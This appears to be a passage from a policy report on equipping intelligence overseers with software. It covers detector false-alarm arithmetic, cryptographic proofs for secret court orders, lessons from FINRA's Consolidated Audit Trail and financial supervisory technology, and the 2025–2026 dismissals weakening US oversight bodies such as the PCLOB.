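Sweden's inspectors reportedly ran statistical checks on how much material the agencies deleted. But the 2019 account doesn't report how many violations the Swedish or Danish methods found, or how many of their warnings were false. It is also unclear how many overseers use such tools in 2026. Without results, the case for these tools depends mostly on reasoning about what they should be able to do.

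The best recent evidence comes from the Netherlands, though it is more about access than software. *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch supervisory committee CTIVD, says the committee has direct access to all relevant information and systems, and that agency staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. The committee chooses its inquiries partly by risk. In a typical inquiry, its staff search the agencies' systems for policies, messages and other documents, then ask agency employees to explain what the staff found. By 2018, the committee was exploring software that would compare the agencies' data and flag deviations from the standard.

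In September 2024 the committee began an inquiry into how the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, handle bulk datasets, and its findings came out almost two years later. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026), the committee found that too many people had access to too much data, and that the services kept data too long and used some of it for purposes the law didn't allow. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group that had forced the services to destroy other data a few years earlier, complains that they haven't learned.

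Its complaint is fair, but the case also suggests that access is not enough. The Dutch committee could already log into the systems, and simple software can count at least two of the types of fault. A program can compare the people who can open a dataset with those who have permission, and the age of the data with the legal limit. The services are now building an application that would automatically end access to data when permission runs out, and they plan to log more of what happens in their systems.

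The Dutch have also linked new powers to the overseers' readiness. The TIB wouldn't assess requests under the temporary law of 2024 unless the supervisory committee, CTIVD, could check how the services used the approvals. Since October 2025 CTIVD has been ready to supervise the whole law except for the automated analysis of data from bulk interception. Even a well-equipped overseer with broad access seems to have found automated analysis the hardest part to prepare for. CTIVD has also announced an inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated analysis.

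### Eighteen real alerts among ten thousand

Suppose an overseer runs a detector for deliberate misuse on a million searches, of which 20 are improper, as in the earlier sampling example. The detector catches 90 per cent of the improper searches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the proper ones. It therefore produces 18 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work.

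The reason is that proper searches are so much more common than improper ones. Let p be the share of searches that are improper, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of proper searches that it wrongly flags. Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to real violations, is then:

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising d from 90 to 100 per cent adds two real alerts, while cutting f from 1 to 0.01 per cent removes about 9,900 false ones. In the table, the number of misuses stays at 20 and d stays at 90 per cent.

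| Searches | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 18 | About 10,000 | 1 in 560 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 18 | About 100 | 1 in 7 | 30 hours |
| 10 million | 1% | 18 | About 100,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 25,000 hours |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1 in 57 | 250 hours |

If software multiplies the number of searches by ten, the number of false alerts also grows tenfold, even if misuse is no more common. A detector that was good enough when human analysts did the searching might therefore produce more alerts than reviewers can handle once AI agents do it.

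Still, even the worse detector is much better than reading at random. A random sample of 10,000 searches has about an 18 per cent chance of including any of the 20 misuses, whereas the 10,000 alerts include 18 of them. A small team could use this detector without reading every alert. If reviewers pick 500 alerts at random, which takes 125 hours to read, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one is a real misuse, compared with about 1 per cent for 500 searches picked from the whole log.

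Running the alerts through a second detector as good as the first would cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only if the two made unrelated mistakes. In practice, both will flag an analyst who starts a new job or works through the night during a crisis. The second detector would also miss some of the real cases, leaving 16 of the 20 instead of 18. Vieth and Wetzling warn that a detector that requires too many suspicious signs at once may produce no alerts at all.

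The rates in this example are invented, and an overseer would struggle to measure the real ones. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 per cent, the overseer would have to run the detector on about 30,000 searches known to be proper and get no alerts. Measuring the detection rate is harder because it requires known cases of misuse, and the Justice Department's full review supplied few if any. Even with 20 such cases, a detector that caught 18 could have a true detection rate from about 68 to 99 per cent.

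Overseers could make up more examples of misuse to train a detector, but it might then become good at finding only the misuse its designers had imagined. The abuses that reviewers have already caught are also a biased sample, because they are the ones humans can recognise, so a detector trained on careless agents may not catch careful ones.

This arithmetic matters little at present for the FBI's searches about U.S. persons, because people already review all of them. Detectors would be more useful for the searches that FBI agents label as being about foreigners, which reviewers only sample, and for the many small searches an AI agent might run for each question.

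### Proving that a secret search followed the rules

Good software can help an overseer check an agency's work, but the public still has to take the overseer's word. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, used cryptography to let outsiders check some facts about secret surveillance without seeing the secrets. They designed their system for ordinary American court orders that make technology companies hand over a suspect's data. Judges often seal these orders, and some stay secret indefinitely because everyone forgets about them. In one case of abuse, a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested in 2016 after forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in.

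The system starts with a public ledger. Courts, investigators and companies can add entries to it, but nobody can remove them. When a judge signs an order, she posts a "commitment" to it, a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the order, but she can't change what is inside once she has posted it. She also posts the date when the secrecy should end, so the public knows when to ask her to open the commitment.

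Next, the investigators send their request to the company and post a commitment to that as well. They add a zero-knowledge argument, which is a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement might be that the email address in the request is the same as the one in the judge's order. If the two public commitments are c₁ and c₂, the investigators prove that they know a message m and two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, such that:

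c₁ = Commit(m, r₁) and c₂ = Commit(m, r₂)

Anyone can check the proof without learning the address. If the investigators had asked for a different person's email, they couldn't produce a valid proof. The company then produces the same kind of proof for the data it hands over. Investigators who don't want to reveal which order they are relying on can instead prove that their request matches one of the orders from, say, the past month.

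The last part produces statistics without collecting everyone's records in one place. Suppose a judge has issued seven orders for data from Google. In a simplified version, her computer splits the seven into three numbers that look random but add up to seven, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends one to each of three courts. No court can work out the seven from its own number. Each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the courts combine their totals into the national figure. The actual design uses twelve federal appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve is honest.

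The calculations are practical. In tests with made-up numbers on one powerful computer, the appeals courts' share of the work took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, slightly more judges than the whole federal judiciary has. Counting how many judges had issued more than a certain number of orders took tens of minutes for large groups, which is still fast enough for a yearly report.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, proposes using similar proofs to show that officials' recorded actions are consistent with court decisions the public can't read, including those of the FISA Court.

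Section 702 is a harder case than an ordinary court order, because no judge approves each target and there is often no individual order to compare the surveillance with. The method would fit some of the internal rules better. The FBI could prove, without naming the sales manager, that a lawyer approved the agent's search term before the agent ran the search. But no proof of this kind can show that the agent's reason was true, or that the lawyer was right to accept it.

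Frankle and colleagues also acknowledge that no technology can by itself guarantee that what people log matches what they do. In their system, a company can report investigators who send a request without logging it, and investigators can report a company. If the two collude, they can leave the ledger empty or fill it with consistent false entries. The researchers would leave that case to the trial judge, who should check the ledger before admitting the evidence. This is a weak safeguard for intelligence work, since most of it never reaches a courtroom.

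Cryptography would therefore be most useful against later tampering. An agency that had to publish a cryptographic commitment to its query log every day couldn't quietly rewrite the log after an inspector asked for it. The gain would be modest, but the method would need no new theory and would reveal almost nothing about the log's contents.

### Should overseers match the agencies?

The argument for giving overseers comparable tools is that an overseer with a spreadsheet can't check an agency with a language model. DCAF's *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization*, a 2024 guide from a Geneva centre that advises governments on security institutions, says overseers get less support than intelligence services to keep up with digital technology. They also have far less money. In 2018, Germany's three federal intelligence services had about €1.4 billion, while the staff of the parliamentary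 oversight committee and the commission that approves interception had €3 million, or about 0.2 per cent of that amount. The €3 million leaves out some of the other bodies that check the services.

Overseers don't need budgets as large as the agencies', and Vieth and Wetzling don't ask for them. An agency has to collect messages around the world, translate them and interpret them, while an overseer mainly has to check what the agency did, using records that are usually much smaller than the messages. A useful kind of parity would mean that an overseer could see whatever it needed to reconstruct a decision and had enough computing power and skill to analyse it. Counting deletions takes a database and someone who can write a query, but testing a model that ranks thousands of people takes much more, and the one or two experienced data analysts that the 2019 paper recommends now look like too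 few.

More funding can't make up for a bad log. Some overseers who work with exported copies have found entries that record only that a file changed, not who changed it or how. Emil Bock Greve, who led the Danish board's secretariat, told Vieth and Wetzling that overseers have to test the logging tools themselves. An inspector could run a hundred searches from an analyst's terminal, using every menu and search box, and check how many appear in the log. This test might have exposed the FBI's filter. Companies can provide another check. British telephone and internet companies must report certain interception errors to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, so he doesn't have to rely only on the agencies' records.

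Giving overseers their own access to these systems creates security risks. Every new connection is another way in for a foreign spy, and an overseer's copy of the logs would amount to a list of everyone the agency was interested in. Vieth and Wetzling reply that overseers in the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland have shown that they can protect such systems, and that oversight staff who follow the agency's security rules are no more vulnerable than the agency's own staff. This is reasonable, but two well-guarded copies are still a bigger risk than one. Keeping the data on the agency's premises would reduce the risk, but overseers would then lose the benefit of having exported copies that the agency can't alter afterwards.

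Governments also object that independent bodies would intrude on the executive's responsibilities and waste money by repeating audits the agencies already do. Vieth and Wetzling find the duplication objection more convincing. An overseer could save a lot of work by testing the agency's monitoring tools instead of building new ones. It should still run some checks of its own, because the agency's tools will find only what the agency chose to look for.

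A pattern detector also monitors employees, including those who might report wrongdoing. Someone gathering documents for an inspector general can look much like someone stealing them. If the alert goes to the agency's managers before it goes to the overseer, the tool could expose the employee the overseer most needs to hear from.

### When people stop questioning the software

A reviewer who gets 10,000 alerts, of which 18 are real, will close hundreds of false ones for every real one. After a few weeks, the 15 minutes spent on each alert may shrink to two, and the reviewer may close a real alert out of habit. Computer security teams have the same problem with intrusion warnings, and Vieth and Wetzling advise overseers to learn from that field's research on "attention fatigue".

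The opposite mistake is to trust the software when it flags nothing. If a program gives a search a low score, probably nobody will review the search, so nobody will learn that the score was wrong. The Danish method has a similar problem, because a system gets no penalty points if the agency's internal checks found no errors, even though those checks may have been careless. Vieth and Wetzling worry that the total could give overseers a false sense of completeness. DCAF warns that growing dependence on digital tools will erode intelligence analysts' own judgement. It could also erode the judgement of the people who audit them.

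An overseer can test for both mistakes. It can have reviewers read a random sample of the searches that the software passed, and add false entries to see whether the software and the staff catch them. It can also have reviewers write down their own opinion before they see the model's score, and record how often they disagree with it. If they never disagree, either the software is excellent or they have stopped checking, and the false entries should show which.

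People can change their behaviour to avoid any fixed check once they know what it looks for, and more predictable checks are easier to avoid. Vieth and Wetzling favour publishing the general method so that the public can judge it, while mixing planned and unannounced inspections. Overseers would also have to keep updating their detectors, because a good result from last year may only mean that the remaining misuse has moved elsewhere.

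The last weakness is that some tools depend on the agency's help. Vieth and Wetzling expect overseers to run filter tests and data-sharing alerts on systems that the agency maintains, although overseers could operate a deletion monitor or a risk score more independently. The agency can change a data format and break the overseer's program, perhaps by accident. Sharing a supplier with the agency is also a risk. If the same company's model writes an analyst's reasons and then scores them for the overseer, its scores may well favor its own style, and any blind spot in the model will affect both the search and the review. An overseer could use a different supplier, or keep a few simple counts that don't need a model.

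## What does automated supervision of banks and markets show?

Financial regulators have used oversight software on a huge scale for years, while most of the tools proposed for intelligence overseers remain untested. Regulators use this software, which they call supervisory technology, to monitor the firms and markets they supervise. Finance is the closest large comparison because its regulators, like intelligence overseers, have limited staff and watch machines that act far faster than anyone can read. American exchanges carried 8.8 billion price quotes for options on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion on a typical day in March 2025, according to staff figures in the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

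The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that supervises about 3,200 brokerage firms under the SEC, does much of the daily monitoring. It processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). An event is one step in the life of an order, such as a change or a cancellation. The FBI counted 7,413 search terms about U.S. persons in all of 2025, so the number of log entries isn't what makes intelligence oversight hard to automate.

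### One order, from broker to case

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and the SEC found that regulators' records were too patchy for them to reconstruct what had happened. FINRA ran the main audit trail for shares at the time, but only its own members reported to it. FINRA had to collect the exchanges' records separately and merge them. In 2012 the SEC ordered FINRA and the exchanges to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail for shares and options. They declared it complete in July 2024.

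Suppose a trader uses a trick called spoofing to buy a share cheaply. Through one broker, he places large sell orders that he never means to carry out. Other traders see them, expect the price to fall and lower their own offers. He then buys through a second broker on a different exchange and cancels the sell orders. Neither broker sees the whole trick. An older system, in which regulators ask brokers for records of past trades, wouldn't reveal it either, because those records don't include cancelled orders.

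The Audit Trail catches the missing half because brokers and exchanges must report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. They must use common data formats and timestamps, and brokers must synchronise their clocks.

Software run by a FINRA subsidiary then links the reports. Each firm gives an order its own identifier. When one broker passes the order to another, the software matches the two firms' identifiers. It repeats this until the chain is complete, then gives the whole chain a single number. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". A coded customer number also lets regulators see that the cancelled sell orders and the purchase belonged to the same person, without showing his name.

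Linking the records takes days. Under relief that the SEC granted in 2025, the final links must be ready by 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade, according to a law firm's summary, Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025). The SEC relaxed some deadlines further in March 2026. The linked record therefore can't provide real-time alerts, but it arrives much sooner than an audit that the law allows 180 days to finish.

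FINRA's programs search the data for suspicious patterns, such as large sell orders cancelled just after a purchase, and produce an alert when they find one. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as news that changed the trader's mind, and asks the brokers who the customer is, because the Audit Trail no longer holds names. If the suspicion remains, investigators take over. FINRA can punish its member firms and the people who work for them, but it has to refer an outside customer to the SEC or another authority. In 2025 it made 1,729 referrals and conducted more than 6,500 investigations or examinations prompted by a particular concern. Many of those start with a complaint or a tip, so the software can't be credited with all of them.

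### Has it caught more wrongdoing?

In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) writes that the Audit Trail has "undoubtedly strengthened the detection of fraud, insider trading, and market manipulation". That is plausible, since regulators can now see cancelled orders across every exchange, but it is the judgement of the system's heaviest user, and nobody knows how many manipulators went undetected before the Audit Trail or how many still do.

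Referral counts don't show whether human investigators are keeping pace with automated trading. Over the five years covered by an excerpt from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, average daily events ranged from 315 billion to 716 billion, while market-abuse referrals ranged from 1,369 to 1,935. The busiest of those years had the fewest referrals. In 2025, events exceeded the total for any of those years, but referrals were again in the usual range. Misconduct may depend on the number of dishonest traders rather than the number of orders their computers send, or FINRA's investigators may be able to handle only so many cases, however many alerts they get. Both explanations fit the figures, but they have opposite implications for an intelligence overseer that buys a detector and hires nobody to follow up its alerts.

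FINRA punishes brokers less often than it used to. It brought more than 1,300 claims and actions against them in 2015, over three times as many as in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. A lawyer quoted there partly attributes the decline to years of rising share prices. Better compliance or weaker enforcement could also explain it.

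The finances are easier to judge. When the SEC approved the plan for the Audit Trail in 2016, it expected running costs of $55.8 million a year and about 14.6 trillion records. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and its first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Critics are right to call this an overrun, but the volume had grown more than tenfold and the cost less than fivefold. The cost per million records was about $1.60, compared with the expected $3.80 or so.

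The 2026 budget was about $156 million. Some of the later savings reduced what regulators can see. The operator may now delete data more than three years old and create provisional links only when a regulator asks for them, according to a March press release by the SEC (2026).

The staff cost far more than the database. FINRA spent $1.7 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of its expenses usually go on pay and benefits. At $250,000 a person, that would cover about 4,500 people, though many of them run exams, register brokers or settle disputes. FINRA offered staff a voluntary buyout that year and expects technology to do more of the work. But it is the world's most automated market regulator, and its payroll is still more than 50 times the budget of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

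The dispute over who controls the Audit Trail has lasted longer than its construction, and engineers had worked out how to link billions of orders before the owners could agree on who should pay for the system. Each exchange has one vote on major decisions, as does FINRA. In June 2026, four groups of exchanges with common owners held 21 of the 28 votes, and any major decision needed 19, so as few as two groups could block it. An appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in 2025. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control and pay for the system with money from Congress, according to an SEC press release (2026). The change was unlikely before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, published in August.

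### Tools in use, pilots and Wirecard

Evidence from other countries is broader but less detailed. In 2019 a research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, counted 99 supervisory technology projects at 39 financial authorities, many of them still experiments. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university research group, has since surveyed authorities regularly and finds that most of those that answer use at least one such tool. But an authority with a simple dashboard counts the same as one with a trained fraud detector, and authorities keen on technology are probably more likely to reply.

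Rwanda's central bank runs one of the better-known working systems. It takes data directly from the computers of banks, insurers and mobile-money companies, in some cases every 15 minutes, so supervisors don't have to wait for firms to fill in forms. The central bank of the Philippines tested a prototype that reportedly cut the time for processing a bank's report from about half an hour to a few seconds. Both authorities say they gained speed, but neither example shows that supervisors discovered more failing banks. This is typical of the field, because missed frauds are harder to count than saved hours.

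The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, illustrates the limits of faster data. In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspected accounting fraud at the company. The German regulator, BaFin, suspected traders of manipulating the share price, imposed a two-month ban on betting against the stock, and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist.

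Trading software could hardly have prevented this. People who bet against a share just before bad news comes out do look like manipulators, and an alert about them would have been technically correct. The fraud was in the company's own accounts, which BaFin did not check directly because it supervised Wirecard's bank and not the whole group. A comparison with outside records finally exposed the missing money, when two banks in the Philippines said that they held no such accounts and that the documents were false. An intelligence agency's query log is more like Wirecard's accounts than like the Audit Trail, because the agency under review writes all of it.

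### Which conditions carry over?

FINRA's software works as well as it does because of several conditions unrelated to its programming. Intelligence oversight meets some of them, and a legislature could create others.

| Condition | American markets | Intelligence oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports in one format | Yes | In part; a law could require it |
| Records from several parties | Yes, from brokers and exchanges | A law could require it for collection; secrecy largely rules it out for searches |
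| Power to punish | Fines, suspensions and bans | Mostly missing; a law could supply it |
| Supervisor separate from the supervised | Mostly | In some countries; a law could require it |
| Many known violations | Yes | No, and secrecy makes them hard to collect |
| Victims who may notice | Often | Rarely, because of secrecy |

A common format is the easiest feature of financial supervision to copy. The NSA, the CIA and the FBI count their searches in different ways, and the Justice Department waits for the FBI to send its logs. Congress could make every agency record searches in one format and deliver them automatically to an overseer with the right clearances. It should expect delays, since the Audit Trail was completed 12 years after the SEC ordered it. But the exchanges had to connect thousands of firms, far more than the handful of agencies Congress would have to connect.

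Compulsory reports can still be wrong. FINRA fined Goldman Sachs $1.4 million for reporting 36.6 billion order events inaccurately, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the events FINRA processes in a day, and the fine was roughly four cents per thousand events.

The ability to compare records from different parties is the condition that intelligence oversight will lack most. If a broker reports sending an order that no exchange reports receiving, software can show where the chain of records breaks. A search inside an agency's database involves no other party whose records could be compared. Collection from an email company does, because the company knows which accounts it has handed over. An overseer could check for accounts that appear in only the company's list or only the NSA's targeting records, without the company needing any new information.

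For searches, the best substitute is a second record from a different part of the agency's own system. The search tool logs what analysts ask for, and the storage system could separately log every message that anyone opens. Comparing the two logs would have shown agents using the FBI's first filter to open an American's messages without a matching search. This method would reveal errors and overlooked features, but it would be less reliable against an agency that wanted to deceive its overseer, because the agency controls both records.

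FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Fining an intelligence agency would achieve little, because taxpayers would pay and the money would go back to the treasury. FINRA's bans are a better model. It barred 187 people from the brokerage business in 2025 and suspended another 235. The FBI already suspends employees' access to raw FISA data after an improper search, and Congress could give an outside overseer the power to do the same without the FBI's consent.

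FINRA is less separate from the industry than it looks. The firms it supervises pay most of its fees and have representatives on its board, although FINRA must submit proposed fees to the SEC, which also examines its work. British and Dutch intelligence overseers are in some ways more separate from the agencies they check than FINRA is from those firms, but the American reviewers who read the most records are not.

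Years of investigations have given FINRA thousands of examples of misconduct, with the orders that preceded each one. It can test a new detector on these cases before using it. Although the cases include only manipulators who were caught, the FBI's reviewers have almost nothing comparable. Overseers in allied countries could pool their cases if governments allowed it, but the details that would make a case useful for testing are often the ones an agency most wants to keep secret. Planted test entries can make up for part of the shortage of cases.

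Discussions of oversight software seldom cover the last row of the table, though it may matter as much as any other. FINRA assessed about 15,000 investor complaints in 2025. Investors get account statements and may notice missing money, whereas the Ohio sales manager isn't told which analysts read his mail. A market manipulator also has to move a price to make a profit, which leaves a trace in the data FINRA searches, but an agent who reads a former partner's messages may use what he learns in a conversation that no database records. To detect this kind of abuse, an intelligence overseer would have to rely on software more than FINRA does, and with worse data.

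### A list of everyone the agencies suspect

To copy the Audit Trail, an intelligence overseer would need a central record of who searched for whom and why. Foreign spies would badly want that record, and so would a government hoping to learn which of its opponents had already attracted an agency's attention, or an official worried that the agency was investigating him.

The SEC originally planned to put Social Security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth in the Audit Trail. It dropped the Social Security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and the names and addresses of Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it let the operator remove the personal details already stored. A trade group for securities firms had told the SEC that collecting these details violated investors' Fourth Amendment rights. A class action disputes the SEC's authority to require the Audit Trail at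 all.

Removing the names mostly moved the danger rather than ending it. Regulators still need to identify spoofers, so they ask brokers for names, usually through the older request system. An industry group warned the SEC that a single reply through that system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text. Regulators can also still use the coded number in the Audit Trail to follow one investor across every broker and exchange, and they need only one successful request to attach a name to it.

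An intelligence overseer could use the same design. Its central log would hold a code for each person, and the agency would keep the names. The overseer could then see that several analysts had searched for the same unidentified American 40 times in a month. But if the overseer had to ask the agency who was behind a code, the agency would learn which of its searches looked suspicious and could prepare an explanation. A broker similarly learns that someone is interested in a customer when FINRA asks for the customer's name. The overseer would do better to hold the key that links codes to names itself, in a separate system that records every use and needs two people to open it.

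The people who supervise markets also need oversight. In its April release, the SEC asked how to stop "a bad actor" on its staff or at an exchange from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". It also asked whether artificial intelligence could detect misuse of the data. The rule it proposed in November would limit access to authorised staff with a regulatory purpose, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Such limits are sensible, but staff could still give a false purpose, as FBI staff can in a query log.

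The most reliable protection is to hold less data. Deleting records after three years, as the SEC now allows, would limit what a thief could steal, but it could also destroy evidence that an overseer needs. MI5 had stored data unlawfully for more than four years before it told the Commissioner. An overseer that deleted its own records after three years would have lost the first year of evidence by then.

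## Is capacity the main limit, or independence?

An overseer with complete logs, good software and plenty of staff can still achieve nothing if a president can dismiss it, an agency can refuse to answer it, or everyone can ignore what it finds. If oversight usually fails for these reasons, better tools won't help much. Recent events in the United States come close to a natural test of this idea. The FBI searches for Americans far less often than it did in 2021, and two teams read every such search it records. Since January 2025, however, the President has dismissed several of the people who check those teams.

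### A board with one member

On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), asking them to resign within two days. They refused, and President Trump dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also dismissed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a five-seat board that needs three members for a quorum.

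On 21 May the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled that both men remained members and that the President could remove them only for cause. Judge Reggie Walton reasoned that unlimited power to dismiss members would make the Board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

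An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit largely accepted the administration's legal case. The Board is part of the executive branch and its members report only to the President, so they normally serve as long as he wants them to. Congress must use very clear language to limit his power to remove such officials, and the Board's statute contains none. Courts have sometimes inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the Board analyses and advises.

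LeBlanc and Felten argue from the statute's history that Congress gave board members fixed terms and deleted wording under which they had served at the President's "pleasure" (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). The Justice Department finds it "particularly implausible" that the 2007 rewrite limited removal (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

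The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). On 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although Congress had expressly protected them. The ruling left open whether the same applies to a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". The Board has a fair claim to be such a body, since it can't order anybody to do anything, but its statute would still lack express protection against removal. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 17 November that the D.C. Circuit had heard the appeal. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

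Even a complete victory wouldn't restore the quorum. Felten's term had expired, and under Walton's order he could stay only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc could return because his term runs to January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) still works. Its staff recently found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity", according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, and a captured office would be unlikely to have published that finding. The staff could also publish their April report on Section 702 because a Board with a quorum had approved the project in December 2024, though no Board with a quorum voted on the report's conclusions.

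Those conclusions were much friendlier than the last ones. In 2023 the Board warned of "significant privacy and civil liberties risks", and the three members Trump later dismissed formed the majority that recommended requiring FISA Court approval for FBI searches about Americans. Williams dissented from that recommendation. The 2026 report calls the programme's protections "robust" and raises the concern that the FBI searches too little. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nextgov that it was "a BethCLOB report". That is a bit unfair to the staff, because the FBI's compliance had improved and a full Board might have softened its view too, but nobody was left on the Board to write a dissent.

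### Inspectors general and the FBI's auditors

On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch, who oversaw the Defense Department and had earlier been the NSA's inspector general. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* places the dismissals among wider firings that judges had found likely illegal. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The law can therefore delay a dismissal and make it public, but it can't prevent one.

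The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, but he left for another post that summer. William Blier was the office's acting head on 2 October, when it announced its review of the FBI's searches (DOJ OIG, 2025). The review credits outside and internal oversight with exposing the FBI's earlier violations. It also criticises the Bureau for leaving its own auditors short of staff, so an office with a temporary head could evidently still criticise the FBI.

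Gizmodo's *FBI Director Kash Patel Abruptly Closes Internal Watchdog Office Overseeing Surveillance Compliance* cites a May 2025 *New York Times* report that Patel had closed those auditors' office, the Office of Internal Auditing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, however, describes a reorganisation. In March 2025 the FBI told the auditors that it would move their office into its Inspection Division and abolish the post of the assistant director who led them. She resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The reorganisation was still awaiting Justice Department approval that autumn.

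According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the audits were still running in April 2026, so "closed" is too strong. But the auditors now have a more junior leader, with more people above him and less chance of winning an argument with the head of a field office, and a count of audited searches wouldn't show that loss.

### What Congress gets to see

Since 2024 the law has let some members of Congress attend FISA Court proceedings, where they could hear about a problem before they read about it in an official summary. Those members still disagree with the Justice Department over its limits on their access, according to the Volokh Conspiracy. Members outside the intelligence and judiciary committees usually know much less, and they had to vote on Section 702 this year while the court's March ruling was secret.

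A lawsuit by the Cato Institute shows how slowly the FBI can release even a few pages. In March 2026 a judge ordered it to process 28 pages about its violations, including letters to and from Congress, by 10 April. Eddington (2026), in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*, writes that the FBI finished its review on 23 March but sent nothing until 13 April, two days before an expected House vote, when it released 14 heavily redacted pages and withheld the rest. Eddington works for Cato and is hardly neutral, and a public records case doesn't prove that the FBI hid anything from the committees, which receive reports of breaches directly. But the delay suggests that the FBI felt little urgency about informing anyone else.

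Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026). From 3 January they will have more power to question the government, because they will choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and issue subpoenas. They can't fill the Board's seats, because the President nominates its members. The Senate could press Trump to nominate Democrats, but *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (Privacy Daily, 2025) reports that LeBlanc has asked what would stop him from dismissing them again. Trump can also veto any law that strengthens the Board. The Democrats' best leverage is the new statute the government will need by March, which they can refuse to pass until the government answers their questions.

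### Orders and recommendations

The bodies that have suffered most since 2025 are ones that can only recommend.

| American body | Can it order a change? | Can the President remove its members? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Yes | No, they are federal judges with life tenure | Still reviewing the programme |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No | Yes, while the 2025 stay stands | One member out of five |
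| Inspectors general | No | Yes, after 30 days' notice to Congress | About 17 dismissed in January 2025 |
| Congressional committees | Only by passing laws or cutting funds | No | Control changes on 3 January |

The power to order a change helps, but compliance can take years. In 2018 the FISA Court held that the FBI's search procedures, as agents applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its systems in 2019 to make agents write down a reason for each search about a U.S. person, but reviewers still found widespread violations in 2020 and 2021. The court issued further orders, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes real improvement only after a second round of changes in 2021 and 2022. A board that could only recommend would have had to persuade the FBI to make those changes, and the FBI would have been free to stop after the first round.

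In 2022 the Dutch supervisory committee upheld a complaint by Bits of Freedom and issued a binding order for the intelligence services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. This year the committee found that the same services were again keeping bulk data too long, so the order had not ended the practice.

In Britain, the government can delay an oversight committee's report and reject its recommendations. In 2019, the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, finished a report on Russian interference. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had the final text in October but didn't clear it for publication before the general election in December. The report came out in July 2020 and recommended that the intelligence agencies assess whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The government rejected the recommendation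 the same day.

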